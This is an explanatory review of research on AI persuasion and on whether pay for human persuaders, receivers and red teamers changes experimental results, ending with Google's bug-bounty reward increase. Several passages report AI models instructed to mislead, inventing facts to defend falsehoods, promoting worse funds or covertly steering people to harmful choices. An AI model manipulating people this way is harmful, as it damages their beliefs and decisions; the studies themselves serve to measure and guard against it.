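Claude's success was most clearly linked to its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which it used more often than humans did. Quiz takers complied more when persuaders used these words. This too is a correlation, but if sounding certain does work, humans could easily do the same, and advising the human persuaders to do so might have helped them more than offering a bigger prize.

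Claude also had more facts to draw on. It told one quiz taker that Luther was Martin Luther's first name, and when the quiz taker asked for evidence, it cited the registry of a monastery in Erfurt. A human persuader asked to defend the same falsehood could only insist that the name was "Luther Martin". The rules barred participants from using web search or AI, so even a very motivated person could not have looked up better material, as a professional fraudster could.

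### How the lead changed during the quiz

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the first question to about four at the tenth. The humans' success rate stayed level, which suggests they weren't losing interest, but it could also have stayed level if they had made little effort from the start.

Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude tried to mislead them, their compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Quiz takers may also have noticed Claude's style, since an automated count found more repeated phrases in its messages than in the humans'.

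The 7.6-point lead is therefore an average over a quiz of this length. A one-question quiz would probably have produced a larger lead and a 20-question quiz a smaller one, even if the humans had tried equally hard in both. An evaluator who asks whether better pay would have closed the gap also has to specify which point in the conversation they mean.

The result was weaker with another model. In a follow-up with 559 new participants, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 against the human persuaders from the earlier study, comparing them on the two types of question that both studies used. DeepSeek was 3.2 points ahead overall, a difference that could be due to chance. It was clearly ahead only when arguing for the wrong answer, with 34.7% compliance against 28.2% for humans.

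Both models were compared with the same human baseline. Any lack of effort by the humans would have inflated both models' leads equally, so it cannot explain why Claude was 4.6 points more persuasive than DeepSeek on the shared questions. But the two models' quiz takers took part in separate studies, so differences between the two groups could explain some of that gap.

### When paid humans matched the model

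Walter (2026), in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, found no clear difference between paid human persuaders, a chatbot and a page of text. The main comparison included 847 Americans who were either for or against the United States admitting fewer immigrants each year. The aim was to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale. Some chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Others chatted with a person from the opposite side, who would earn $1 if their partner's opinion changed. The rest read a list of arguments, which the human persuaders and GPT-4o could also use.

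Average opinion moved towards the middle in all three groups, and their final distances from it did not differ significantly. The change was smallest with human persuaders, where it could have been due to chance. Walter had no no-persuasion control group, so some of the movement may have come from asking people the same question twice. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the three methods were equally effective.

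Still, the page of text is a useful test of the sceptic's argument. It did at least as well as people with a dollar at stake, even though its delivery involved no effort and it couldn't be adjusted when a reader objected or got bored. If most of the persuasion came from the arguments themselves, extra effort by the person delivering them could add little.

The conversations also give no reason to think that a larger bonus would have made the human persuaders more persuasive by getting them to make more arguments. GPT-4o used a median of five different arguments and the human persuaders used three. In the chats with GPT-4o, each extra argument went with about a tenth of a point less movement on the seven-point scale. In the human chats, the number of arguments made no difference. These figures don't show that extra arguments backfire, because stubborn people may draw out more arguments.

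*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found a similar result for older models. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the models' average lead over humans was negligible, at *g* = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On the same scale, the quiz results imply a lead of about 0.38 for Claude. The quiz study paid its persuaders and found a much larger AI lead than the average study did, which is the opposite of what the sceptic would expect. But the quiz also differed from most of the other studies in its model, subject and use of live conversation.

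Pay may have affected the results even though the average difference is near zero. If unmotivated humans matched the models, motivated ones might have beaten them. The meta-analysis cannot show whether this is so, because it compared studies by model, topic and format, but not by what the persuaders could earn. It is also out of date as a guide to current models, since its search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of its 12 estimates come from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

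### Campaign advertisements and expert persuaders

When political advertisements serve as the human baseline, it is hard to argue that the human persuaders were not trying. Campaigns pay for the advertisements to win votes, and the careers of the people who make them depend on the results.

In the first comparisons, messages from humans were about as persuasive as AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video, chosen because it had been very persuasive in an earlier study. In the video, a teacher explained why he wanted illegal immigrants to be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. The video increased support for immigrants' access to benefits by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the chat increased it by 0.36.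 Five weeks later the two effects were still almost the same. In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues, and on one measure the advertisements did slightly better.

Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models in August 2025 on the same tuition policy. A short campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. Grok 4, the least persuasive of the four, raised it by 18.8. A second advertisement, about the minimum wage, did not play because of a technical fault, so the researchers used its result from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. They estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6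 for the chatbots.

Low effort probably doesn't explain these gaps, but the format may explain some of them. A one-minute advertisement contains about 150 words at an ordinary speaking rate, whereas the chatbots typically wrote 614 and could respond to each person's objections. In the earlier experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chatbot typically wrote only 281 words, so longer conversations may explain some of the improvement since then. Advertisements also have to reach voters who would never agree to discuss tuition fees with a chatbot, whereas the researchers paid participants for their attention.

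Comparing the model with experts who argue in the same text format avoids most of these problems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions and then discussed it with either a human or an AI. Some of the human persuaders were crowdworkers, and others were professional canvassers, world championship debaters or winners of the researchers' three-week, four-round persuasion tournament. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. The project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*.

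The bonus scheme was also better designed than a prize for the top few, because it rewarded every improvement, however far behind the persuader started. Persuaders earned £15 per conversation multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50. By comparison, persuaders in the quiz experiment earned an average bonus of about £1.41 for ten questions. Persuaders could also prepare between their briefing and the session, but were not paid for it.

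This is the strongest evidence so far that AI's lead in text conversations does not depend on weak or unmotivated opponents. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pay, because champion debaters also differ from crowdworkers in skill and experience. Experts may also have advantages in a live debate or a doorstep conversation that they lose in text conversations.

### When a bonus makes an appeal less convincing

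A bonus can also make people less persuasive. *When Payment Undermines the Pitch*, by Barasch, Berman and Small, reports experiments on people raising money for causes they already supported. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Paying Do-Gooders Makes Them Less Persuasive*, the researchers asked 36 people at a breast cancer charity event to record a video appeal, and offered some of them $1 for every $10 their video raised. Another 243 people each watched one video and received $3, which they could keep or donate. Viewers donated less when the fundraiser had been offered a bonus, even though they didn't know about the bonuses.

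College students who made appeals for community organisations showed the same pattern, and viewers rated those with a bonus as less sincere. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, the fundraisers with a bonus did not see themselves as less sincere than those without one. In a further test, the researchers promised to match whatever a fundraiser raised, so that success benefited the charity instead of the fundraiser. These fundraisers did as well as those without any incentive.

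The first experiment had only 36 fundraisers, so a few charismatic people in one group could have influenced the result, however many viewers watched them. The second experiment makes this less likely. The matching result also suggests that the problem was personal gain, not the pressure of having a target.

The effect may be much weaker in a trivia quiz, where persuaders aren't promoting a cause and quiz takers are judging facts rather than motives. It may also be weaker in text, which hides the persuader's face and voice. The effect matters most for studies in which a person and a chatbot compete to raise money for charity or win support for a cause. Giving the human a personal bonus to make the contest fair may weaken the human's appeal and exaggerate the chatbot's lead. Donating the bonus to the cause would avoid the conflict, but would give extra motivation only to persuaders who care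 about the cause.

### What the same bonus for everyone cannot measure

Liu and colleagues offered every human persuader a chance at the same prize, and Walter offered every persuader the same dollar. These persuaders all had something to gain, but without a comparison group on a flat fee, the experiments don't show whether the bonus made them more persuasive. Claude's lead over persuaders without a bonus might have been 12 points, or it might just as easily have been the same 7.6, in which case the sceptic's objection never applied to this task.

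The fundraising experiments compared persuaders with and without a bonus, and the quiz needs the same comparison. A researcher could recruit all the persuaders on identical terms and then offer a randomly chosen half of them a bonus. Claude would not need to take part again, so the researcher would compare only two groups of humans and could avoid the very large samples usually needed to detect interactions.

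A fair comparison would still need more people than most persuasion studies recruit. Individual compliance rates in the quiz had a standard deviation of about 19 points. If Liu and colleagues had split their 354 human persuaders into two equal groups, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a six-point effect of the bonus, which is most of Claude's lead. Detecting a three-point effect would take about 1,300 persuaders, each paired with a quiz taker. A smaller study that found no significant difference could easily have missed an effect large enough to cut Claude's lead by a third.

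## What the person being persuaded stands to lose

A bonus for the persuader doesn't change the receiver's incentives. In most persuasion studies, the receiver earns a flat fee and loses nothing by accepting a false claim. Research on persuasion suggests that people who care about an outcome become more selective, which can make them easier to persuade when the arguments are good. Putting receivers' own money at stake therefore wouldn't necessarily make them harder to persuade.

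### Why caring more does not always mean resisting more

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued that how people respond to a message depends on how much it matters to them and whether they can think it through. People with a personal stake in the question and enough time and knowledge examine the arguments. Others rely more on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker is an expert.

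In a 1981 experiment, students listened to a case for making everyone pass a final exam before graduating. Some heard that their university might introduce the exam the following year, and others that it might do so in ten years, after they had left. The researchers also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, and whether they came from a professor or a school class. The quality of the arguments had the most influence on students who might have to sit the exam, while the speaker's expertise had the most influence on the others.

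By the same reasoning, raising a receiver's stakes should make a chatbot more persuasive if its arguments are good and less persuasive if they are bad. A study that averaged results across both kinds of chatbot could find no overall effect, even if stakes had a large effect on each.

The prediction also assumes that receivers can tell a good argument from a bad one, but a language model can support a false claim with invented facts that sound real. In the political conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Receivers were also barely more likely to feel their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). These receivers had little at stake and may not have looked for false claims, but even suspicious receivers would have needed a way to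 check what they were told.

Low stakes may matter more if receivers are impressed by the number of claims. The AI in that study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over coached elite debaters disappeared. The extra claims may have persuaded people individually, or their number may have made the case look strong. If their number made the difference, Petty and Cacioppo's account implies that people with more to lose would be less impressed, and the AI's lead over humans would shrink. Nobody varied the receivers' stakes to test this.

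### Paying people to disagree with a group

Psychologists have tested the effect of stakes more directly in experiments on conformity. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors posing as participants had all given the same wrong answer aloud. The real participants, who lost nothing by being wrong, gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although the right one was easy to see.

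*The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) added a reward for accuracy to a conformity experiment. Ninety people did eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two actors who agreed on wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 by finishing in the top 12%, and the rest had no reward for accuracy. When the task was easy, the prize cut the error rate by about half, to 15%. When it was hard, participants who could win the prize followed the actors more often than those who couldn't. A second experiment found again that incentives increased conformity on hard judgments.

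A short calculation shows how the same reward can work in both directions. Suppose a participant thinks her own answer has a probability *q* of being right and the group's answer has a probability *r*. A correct answer earns her *b*, and disagreeing with everyone costs her *s* in embarrassment. She disagrees if

*b* × (*q* − *r*) > *s*

On an easy question, *q* might be 0.95 and *r* 0.05. If a correct answer earns $1, she expects to gain 90 cents by disagreeing, which may outweigh some embarrassment. On a hard question, she may trust the group more than her own eyes, so that *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.6. Disagreeing then costs her an expected 30 cents. So someone who likes to stand by her own answer, and would do so without pay, may follow the group once money is at stake.

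Money therefore makes a receiver more likely to rely on her own judgment if she thinks she knows more than the persuader, and more likely to defer if she thinks she knows less. People discussing obscure trivia with a fluent chatbot will often think it knows more than they do, which may help explain why Claude misled so many quiz takers who could win a bonus for being right.

Baron and colleagues' first experiment had only about 22 people in each of its four groups. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran a larger test with 210 people at the University of Bern and analysed data from 202 of them. Each participant sat in a row with five actors and judged ten sets of lines, and the actors gave the same wrong answer on six of them. Everyone received 20 Swiss francs, and a randomly chosen group also earned one franc for each correct answer.

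The payment lowered the error rate on those six sets from 33% to 25%, or from 1.97 wrong answers per person to 1.47. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Most of the conformity remained. However, participants could lose at most six francs by following the group, and Franzen and Mader left open whether a larger payment would have reduced conformity further.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 online workers the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and randomly varied the reward for a correct answer from nothing to $3. Higher rewards made people choose the popular answer more often, which was sensible if that answer was usually right. In a line-judging study by Fujita and Mori, conformity disappeared when people earned money for their own correct answers, but only ten people were in that condition.

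Many of Asch's participants presumably knew the right answer but gave the wrong one to avoid standing out. Someone chatting privately with an AI has no audience, so a payment can't help her by offsetting public embarrassment. The hard eyewitness task is more like AI persuasion because people in it treated the group's answer as evidence.

### Paying people to judge the news

People may also misjudge political headlines because a false story flatters their own side. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje et al., 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans, some of whom were paid for correctly judging whether headlines were true or false. The payments improved accuracy and reduced partisan bias by about 30%.

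Most of the improvement came from people accepting true news that favoured the opposing party. The payment therefore worked mainly by making people more willing to believe accurate reports they would otherwise have rejected, rather than by making them more suspicious. A bonus for accuracy similarly made Americans learn more from official inflation forecasts.

The payments may have changed what people reported more than what they believed. A partisan who privately suspects that an embarrassing story about her own party is true loses nothing by calling it false, unless her pay depends on the answer. Similarly, when a persuasion study asks receivers for their opinion, some may say they are unmoved because they don't want to concede. Paying them for accuracy could make them look more persuadable without making them any easier to persuade.

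Rathje and colleagues also paid people to identify headlines that their political allies would like, which made them less accurate. Outside a laboratory, rewards for pleasing allies may be more common than rewards for accuracy. Few people earn money from having correct political views, but many would lose their friends' approval if they changed sides. Higher stakes could therefore make someone resist a true argument as firmly as a false one.

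### A choice between funds worth a few pence

Financial advice is a better setting for studying losses, because one option can be worse for everyone. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people on Prolific a choice between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Participants first decided how much of 100 units of experimental currency to invest in each of six periods. They then learned that one fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. However the index performed, the first fund was better for anyone investing 66 units or less per period, and the second was better for anyone investing 67 or more.

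Of the investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The other investors, who did receive advice, chatted with an adviser. They did not know that the adviser had been randomly assigned a fund to promote. The adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
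|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a neutral label | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot labelled as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on its instructions. Adding a bank label and a warning that another participant, representing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on the investor's choice made no detectable difference. Even people who were good at the task were vulnerable. Among those investing 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one.

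Investors were paid £2.50 plus the final value of their savings and investments, converted at £1 per 400 units. But choosing the worse fund cost them very little. Someone who invested 100 units per period kept the equivalent of (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 units of each contribution with the better fund, before any growth, and (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 with the worse one. The index grew by 18% per period on average, so the six contributions together would be worth about 11.1 times a single one, and the two-unit difference would grow to about 22 units, or less than 6p.

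The expected loss from choosing the wrong fund was smallest for people investing close to 67 units and largest, at about 9p, for those investing the minimum of 15. Even if the index rose in every period, nobody could lose more than 13p by choosing the wrong fund. A human adviser's potential gain of £2.50 was at least 28 times the investor's expected loss. Investors could not see how small their loss would be without doing the arithmetic, so some may have believed they had much more to lose.

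The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can mislead people who have a few pence to lose. Greubel and colleagues did not vary how much investors could lose, so they couldn't test whether people would resist better with more at stake. People chose the better fund more often the further their investment was from the point where the two funds were equal. Mistakes cost more further from that point, but the better fund was also easier to recognise, and people had chosen how much to invest.

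The results weakly suggest that investors weighed the advice they received. About 36 in 100 would have chosen the worse fund without advice, and good advice from the neutral chatbot corrected a net 65% of those mistakes. Bad advice reversed only 46% of the choices that would have been right. If higher stakes made people more selective, as Petty and Cacioppo's account predicts, the gap between these two rates should widen. A researcher could test that by repeating the experiment and paying some investors £1 for every 4 units instead of every 400. Choosing the wrong fund would then cost them up to about £9 on average.

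Even with a bigger payment, participants in an experiment would lack some of the protections people have in real life. Someone choosing a pension can wait a week, read an independent comparison or ask a relative, and high stakes give her a reason to do so. A participant who has to decide at the end of a short chat can only think harder about what the adviser has told her. A laboratory test that raised the stakes and found no effect could therefore underestimate how much caution would help outside the laboratory.

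### Harmful choices in imaginary scenarios

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied bad advice when the people receiving it had nothing at stake. They had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with an AI model, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. One version of the model tried to help, while the other two secretly tried to promote a harmful option. One of those two also had a list of psychological tactics to use.

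In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the simpler manipulative model and 28.3% with the helpful one. The paper's abstract gives different figures, 62.3% and 35.8%, so the manipulation added either 33.1 or 26.5 percentage points. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The psychological tactics did not increase the rate of harmful switches in either setting.

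These increases are hard to compare with the 29-point fall in good fund choices that Greubel and colleagues found. Sabour and colleagues counted people who changed from their initial preference to a harmful option, while the fund experiment counted final choices. Someone picking at random would choose a harmful option three times in four in Sabour and colleagues' study, and the worse fund half the time in the fund experiment. Sabour and colleagues also compared a manipulative model with a helpful one, while the 29-point fall is relative to no advice. Any of these differences could hide a large effect of the stakes, so the fact that the results look similar doesn't show that real money made no difference.

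Most people didn't notice the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those who used the simpler manipulative model found it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. They might have looked harder for one if they had had something real to lose, although the bank customers using their own accounts still entered their passwords after the padlock icon disappeared.

### Opinions without a right answer

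Researchers can pay people for picking the better fund or recognising a false headline, but not for having the correct view on immigration, because no view is the correct one. In Franzen and Mader's experiment in Bern, participants judged the lines and then answered five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, with no payment for accuracy. The share saying yes was on average 38 percentage points higher when the actors said yes than when they said no.

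The same limit applies to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion to date. In the study, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking. They received a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but stayed for seven on average. The most persuasive standard version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group.

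A bonus for either changing or keeping an opinion would give people a reason to misreport whether the chatbot had convinced them. Researchers could instead reward accurate answers to related factual questions, such as how many people immigrated last year, but people can learn the right number and still disagree about immigration policy.

If persuasion lasts, that is some evidence that people meant their answers. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that, among people contacted again five to ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness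 to the researcher, although some people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent. People can also keep a new opinion for months without having anything to lose by holding it.

Votes would be a more consequential outcome, but they are difficult to use because ballots are secret. Researchers can ask people how they voted but cannot verify the answers. In the United States, they can also check public records to see whether someone voted, so a study could verify that a chatbot had persuaded people to turn out, but not that it had changed their choice of candidate.

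### Petitions and donations

People give up something real, if small, when they sign a petition or give money to a cause. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both actions in two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to a model about either a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, or an unrelated topic. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation.

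The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models and different persuasion strategies. In the first experiment, participants also received a bonus and could donate any part of it. The persuasive conversations increased donations by 8p on average, or 4.9% of the bonus.

The bonus was randomly set at 50p, £1, £2 or £4, which comes close to varying the receivers' stakes. The conversations with the AI still influenced people who had £2 or £4 to give away, increasing their donations by 12p, or about 4% of the average bonus in those groups. But people with £4 could still give only 10p, so a larger bonus did not force them to risk more by agreeing. A stricter test would vary the cost of agreeing, for example by asking some people for a fixed donation of 50p and others for £4.

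Measuring actions also changes which forms of persuasion look effective. A prompt that told the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, which it increased by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points. The effects on opinions were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on actions were concentrated among people who did. Persuading someone to sign therefore often meant getting a supporter to act rather than changing their mind.

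Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's effects on opinions and on signatures, and warned that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. But their first experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and prompt. It found a correlation of 0.05, and with so few combinations the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The second compared only eight strategies, so its estimate is even less precise. In both experiments, the fact-based prompt's effect on opinions contrasted with its effect on signatures, which is better evidence for the warning.

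The AI also out-persuaded humans when people could give real money. In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, recruited from a firm that had raised money for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with an unrelated conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either on a new donation decision.

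A £1 bonus may be too small to show how people behave when giving costs them a significant amount. In the dictator games run on the same platform, real money made people less generous only in the £5 version. Participants had also just received the bonus for taking part, and someone who gives away 60p of it may be much less willing to set up a monthly payment from her bank account, which street fundraisers often ask for.

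### Losses that participants only believed were real

Testing harmful persuasion is harder, because researchers can't ethically let a chatbot talk people into buying worthless pills. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) instead made people believe they were giving up money. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model argued for or against a public policy, for one of two investment funds, or for one of two food supplements. A comparison group read cards that argued for one of the same options.

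Afterwards, participants could take a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and one that cost money. In the policy study, they could donate some of a £3 bonus, or a local equivalent, to a campaign group. In the finance study, they could invest an extra £1, which might double or halve. In the health study, they could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, and the researchers explained this at the end.

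| Subject | Stated beliefs | Action that cost no money | Action that cost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more with AI | More common with AI | No clear difference |
| Finance | Changed more with AI | No clear difference | More common with AI |
| Health | Mixed results | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The policy results are what someone who doubts low-stakes findings would expect. Compared with the cards, the model changed more opinions and gathered more signatures, but it did not clearly increase donations. The finance results went the other way, although investing the extra £1 was less of a sacrifice than a donation because the investment might pay off. The model had also argued about which fund to choose, not whether to invest the bonus. People may have invested more because the conversation made them feel confident in their plan.

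The health results are hard to attribute to the stakes, because the model had little advantage over the cards even when it was only trying to change beliefs. The cards in that study were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, and people found the model repetitive. Without instructions to use manipulative tactics, the model was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference.

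In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more willing to commit money than those in the other two countries, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues would have ranked the countries differently if they had measured only opinions.

An invented loss works only if participants believe it is real. A person who suspects that the campaign group doesn't exist can "donate" her bonus expecting to get it back, which makes her stakes partly hypothetical. Participants had to stay in the browser window so that they wouldn't discover the deception, but this also prevented them from looking the groups up as a careful donor might. Experimental economists forbid deception partly because participants who learn about it may not believe the next researcher who promises them real money. The method can test harmful choices that would be unethical to make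 real, but repeated use on the same crowdwork platforms could weaken the stakes in other researchers' studies.

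## Whether larger rewards make red teamers find more

A red teamer who gives up early may miss a serious flaw that someone else could find. Offering more money helps only if the red teamer knows how to search further. A security professional might spend weeks on a difficult target for a large enough reward, while a beginner may run out of ideas after twenty minutes regardless of the reward.

### What organisers pay

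Feffer and colleagues list payments or prizes for 12 of the 38 exercises with human attackers that they reviewed, and non-monetary incentives for two. Pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts. They found that red-teaming instructions differ in thirteen ways, including incentives, length, time limits and the skills that participants need.

The best-paid and worst-paid exercises also had different participants and targets. The worst-paid exercise paid $38 to people in South Korea with personal experience of a stereotype, who tried to get chatbots to express it. The best-paid exercise paid $2,000 to cybersecurity professionals for ten hours of work attacking computer systems. If the professionals found more serious flaws, their skills or their target could explain the difference just as well as the pay.

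Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions, not pay. They had an AI model write attacks based on 45 sets of instructions and tried the attacks on five models. About 22% of attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples of what to look for, and about 14% when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm explicitly (15%) than when they did not (19%). The examples and definitions may not have caused these differences, because the researchers adapted the instructions from five real exercises that also differed in other ways. People may also respond to wording differently from a model. Still, a study comparing how much well-paid and badly paid red teamers find should give both groups the same instructions.

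Some people attack chatbots without pay. In interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), red teamers described making a game of it, challenging friends and family to play, and collecting material to post online. Many also wanted to expose risks so that developers would fix them. A bonus would probably make less difference to these people than to crowdworkers with no interest in the task.

Experiments on other creative or unfamiliar work suggest that rewards might help red teamers find more. *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks* reports a field experiment with more than 3,000 people, in which a bonus made teams more likely to complete a non-routine task. In *Incentivizing Creativity* (2016), a laboratory experiment, competing for a prize substantially increased creative output, while an unconditional pay rise did not. There was also no sign that the prize weakened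 people's own interest in the task. An organiser with more money to spend might therefore do better to reward success than to raise the flat fee.

Walter cites Charness and Grieco's finding that money improved creative performance on tasks with a specific goal but not on open-ended ones. So a bonus might help more when red teamers are looking for a named kind of failure than when the organisers ask them to find anything surprising.

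### Google triples its top reward

A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems. Pay depends on results, so someone who searches for a month without finding a flaw earns nothing. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than a decade without a substantial change. It did not change the rewards for flaws in its least important systems.

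*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the reward increase with the six months after it. All its authors worked at Google. The paper counts each distinct flaw once, however many people reported it.

The programme received 35.4 bugs a month before the increase and 48.3 afterwards, a rise of about 13 a month, or 37%. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is 4 to 22, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the number might already have been growing. To check, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July and another to the months from July onwards, then measured the jump between them. They estimated a jump of 10 bugs a month, but the confidence interval ran from −8 to 28, so the data don't clearly show that the new rewards caused the rise.

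The evidence is better for the most valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues measured value by the importance of the affected system, the severity of the attack that the bug made possible, and whether reviewers marked the report as exceptionally good. The top class of systems covered those where a flaw could have global impact. The three measures overlap, since one bug can rank highly on all of them.

Google received three more reports a month of bugs in the most important systems. The published shares imply a rise from about six in the previous year and a half to about 20 in the next six months. The trend lines for these bugs also showed a jump of 2.3 bugs a month in July, and chance alone would produce a jump that large about 3% of the time. Exceptional reports roughly tripled, though the evidence for a sudden jump was weaker. Severe bugs also became more common, but without a clear jump.

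### How strongly the bug hunters responded

Economists describe responses like these with an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the reward:

*η* = (% change in bugs per month) / (% change in average reward per bug)

If rewards double and people find 50% more bugs, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity above 1 means the number of bugs found grew by a larger percentage than the reward.

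| Bugs counted | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| In the most important systems | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | About +125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| In exceptional reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Of high or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |

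Wang and colleagues suggest that bug hunters were already finding most of the easy bugs, but could find more of the difficult ones when the reward was large enough to justify the search. This fits the effort model, which predicts that only a large reward makes slow, difficult work worth starting.

The elasticity of 7.24 is imprecise because it is based on about six bugs from before the reward increase. Two or three more in that period would have lowered it a great deal, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. The estimate also depends on how the reward is measured. Wang and colleagues used the average amount Google paid, which rose by about 125% for this class. Using the top advertised reward, which rose by 222%, would give an elasticity of about 4.

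Average payments can also change when the advertised rewards stay the same. In two other Google programmes that kept their rewards fixed, the average payment rose by 76% over the same period, presumably because the mix of bugs changed. Part of the 177% rise in the main programme may also have come from people finding more valuable bugs, rather than from Google paying more for the same ones. If so, Google's offer rose by less than 177%, and the elasticity for all bugs with respect to that offer would be higher than 0.21.

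Google's monthly spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 after the increase, estimated by multiplying the number of bugs by the average payment. Google spent about $11,500 more for each additional bug, although the bugs were also more valuable on average. An AI company would also pay more for flaws that people would have reported for the old reward, because it can't tell in advance which ones those are.

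### Veterans, newcomers and hobbyists

Google received more valuable bugs both because existing contributors worked differently and because new people joined. People who had taken part before July found more bugs in the most important systems and wrote more exceptional reports, although their share of all bugs did not change noticeably. They seem to have shifted their attention to harder targets.

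The drop in moderately important bugs fits this explanation. Bugs in ordinary Google applications fell from about 29% of the total to 14%, and from roughly ten a month to seven, even though Google had also raised the top reward for them from $31,337 to $75,000. But Google had rewritten its reward categories at the same time, so reviewers may have put some bugs into a higher class than they would have before.

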